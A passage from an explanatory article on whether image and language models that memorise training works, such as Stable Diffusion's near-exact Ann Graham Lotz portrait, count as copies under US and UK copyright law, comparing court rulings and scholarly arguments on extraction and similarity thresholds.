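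The two courts had different evidence and applied different legal rules, so their rulings do not necessarily conflict. In Munich, ChatGPT had output the lyrics in question, which showed that the model could reproduce them. In London, there was no such evidence for any Getty photograph, and Getty accepted that the model stored none. The London claim also depended on the meaning of "infringing copy" in a UK statute on imports.

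Lyrics are also easier to use as evidence than photographs. A judge can compare two texts word by word, while a generated picture is never identical to the original in every pixel, so someone has to decide how similar it must be to count as a copy. Well-known lyrics probably appear on many web pages, and repetition makes memorisation more likely.

The London judge might have reached a different result if Getty had shown that Stable Diffusion could reproduce one of its photographs from a short prompt. Her test requires the article to have contained a copy at some point, and she did not have to decide whether a model that has memorised a picture meets that test.

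### Is a model a copy of what it has memorised?

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that it is, at least under US law. Their argument has four steps:

1. US law defines copies by what people can do with them. A copy is an object from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated". A film disc qualifies although nobody can watch it without a player, and so does a version in lower resolution.
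2. Given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", Stable Diffusion produces a near-exact copy of one photograph of her.
3. The prompt does not contain the photograph. Countless different pictures would fit her name, so the details of this one must have come from the weights.
4. The weights are therefore an object from which the photograph can be reproduced, which makes the model a copy of it.

The third step is a reply to people who say the copy comes from the prompt. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick also infringes copyright, because anyone who measures its length precisely enough and translates the digits into text can find a newspaper article in it. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that the measuring instructions supply the whole article, and that the same method would produce any other text. A model, by contrast, can reproduce only some works. The tests by Kowalczuk and colleagues support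 this for images, because inputs constructed to recover memorised pictures almost never worked for pictures the model had not memorised.

A model may count as a copy without infringing copyright. The work may be out of copyright, the owner may have given permission, or the use may be fair use, a US exception that courts judge case by case. In the Lotz portrait, copyright covers only the photographer's choices, such as lighting and framing, not Lotz's face or hairstyle.

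Haviv and colleagues reject the fourth step, arguing that a file can hold all the information in a work without being a copy of it. Their examples include an encrypted document to which nobody has the key and a deleted file that a specialist could rebuild from a hard drive with enough effort and prior knowledge. Extraction attacks, unlike a document reader opening a normal file, are unreliable and depend on what the attacker already knows. They add that researchers have reconstructed pictures people have seen from scans of their brains, which does not make those brains copies of the pictures.

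These comparisons are persuasive for images that can be recovered only through elaborate reconstruction, but they fit the Lotz portrait poorly, because the model's ordinary software produces it from a name. The user has to know the name, but that is little to know compared with the details of the photograph.

Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a middle position, looking at how a model behaves in practice and finding a copy of a work only if the work is "straightforward to extract". They note that a language model's weights hold statistical relationships instead of files, and that its output depends partly on chance. Copyright law has never had to decide whether information that may or may not produce a work is a copy of it, and the US statute doesn't answer the question.

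This is a prediction about current law. Lemley and Cooper call the result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes. They wrote mainly about language models, so applying their test to image generators extends it. Lemley discloses that he has represented defendants in some of the cases they discuss, including Stability AI's side in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, and that he had no clients as of July 2026. Cooper also co-wrote the essay with Grimmelmann. According to both works, extraction reveals something in the weights. They differ mainly on whether the difficulty of extraction will matter in court.

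### How close, and how hard to get?

The number of copies in a model depends on the similarity threshold. The pixel threshold used in the extraction from Stable Diffusion missed 13 of the 107 copies, and the researchers recognised those 13 by eye. Webster counted 108 exact copies for the first version of Stable Diffusion, or 153 copies if template copies are included. Cooper and Grimmelmann say their argument works with any reasonable threshold, as long as the same one applies to both the output and the model.

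Copyright law has no single threshold either. Haviv and colleagues explain that a standard product photograph usually gets "thin" protection, only against exact or nearly exact copying, while a well-developed fictional character gets "thick" protection, which can extend to new scenes. A generated copy of a shop's photograph of a room, with a different carpet, might therefore count as memorised in an experiment but fall outside the photograph's copyright. Conversely, Cooper and Grimmelmann show generated pictures of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, which copy no training image but may still raise a copyright problem because of the character.

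The effort needed to obtain a copy is just as hard to measure. The same extraction usually required at least ten matching pictures out of 500, or 2 per cent. Stability's online service produced four pictures at a time by default. At a rate of 2 per cent, a user who typed the right caption would have about an 8 per cent chance of getting the copy in the first batch, and would need 50 pictures on average. Someone who did not know which captions to use would have a much harder task, since the bulk search generated about 1.6 million pictures for every copy it found.

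The table shows how both views apply to four ways of recovering a picture. The last column is a guess at how a court might use Lemley and Cooper's test.

| Method | What the person supplies | Has the model memorised it, for Cooper and Grimmelmann? | Straightforward to extract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing "Ann Graham Lotz" | A name | Yes | Probably |
| Searching in bulk | Hundreds of thousands of captions | Yes | Unclear |
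| Inpainting | Part of the picture | Yes, if untrained models can't complete it | Probably not |
| Prompting an edited model | An input constructed for that picture | Yes, if the method fails on other pictures | Probably not |

A court using the "straightforward" test would also have to decide whether safeguards count. Stability blocked certain prompts, which made their outputs harder to get but didn't necessarily change the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann think blocking doesn't affect whether the model is a copy. They compare the model to Google Books, which holds complete scans of books but never shows some of the pages. Under Lemley and Cooper's test, blocking might matter for an online service, but it should matter less for weights that anyone can download and run without the block.

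US courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorised. In 2023 a federal court in California dismissed a claim in *Andersen v. Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was an infringing derivative work, meaning a work based on the plaintiffs' own. Lemley and Cooper treat that claim as a separate question because it relied on the fact of training, not on proof that the model had memorised a particular picture.

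Getty is also suing Stability in the United States, where it plans to use the London court's findings of fact, according to Pinsent Masons. Those findings could help either side, because the experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can reproduce some training images almost exactly, but the judge found no evidence that any of those images belonged to Getty.
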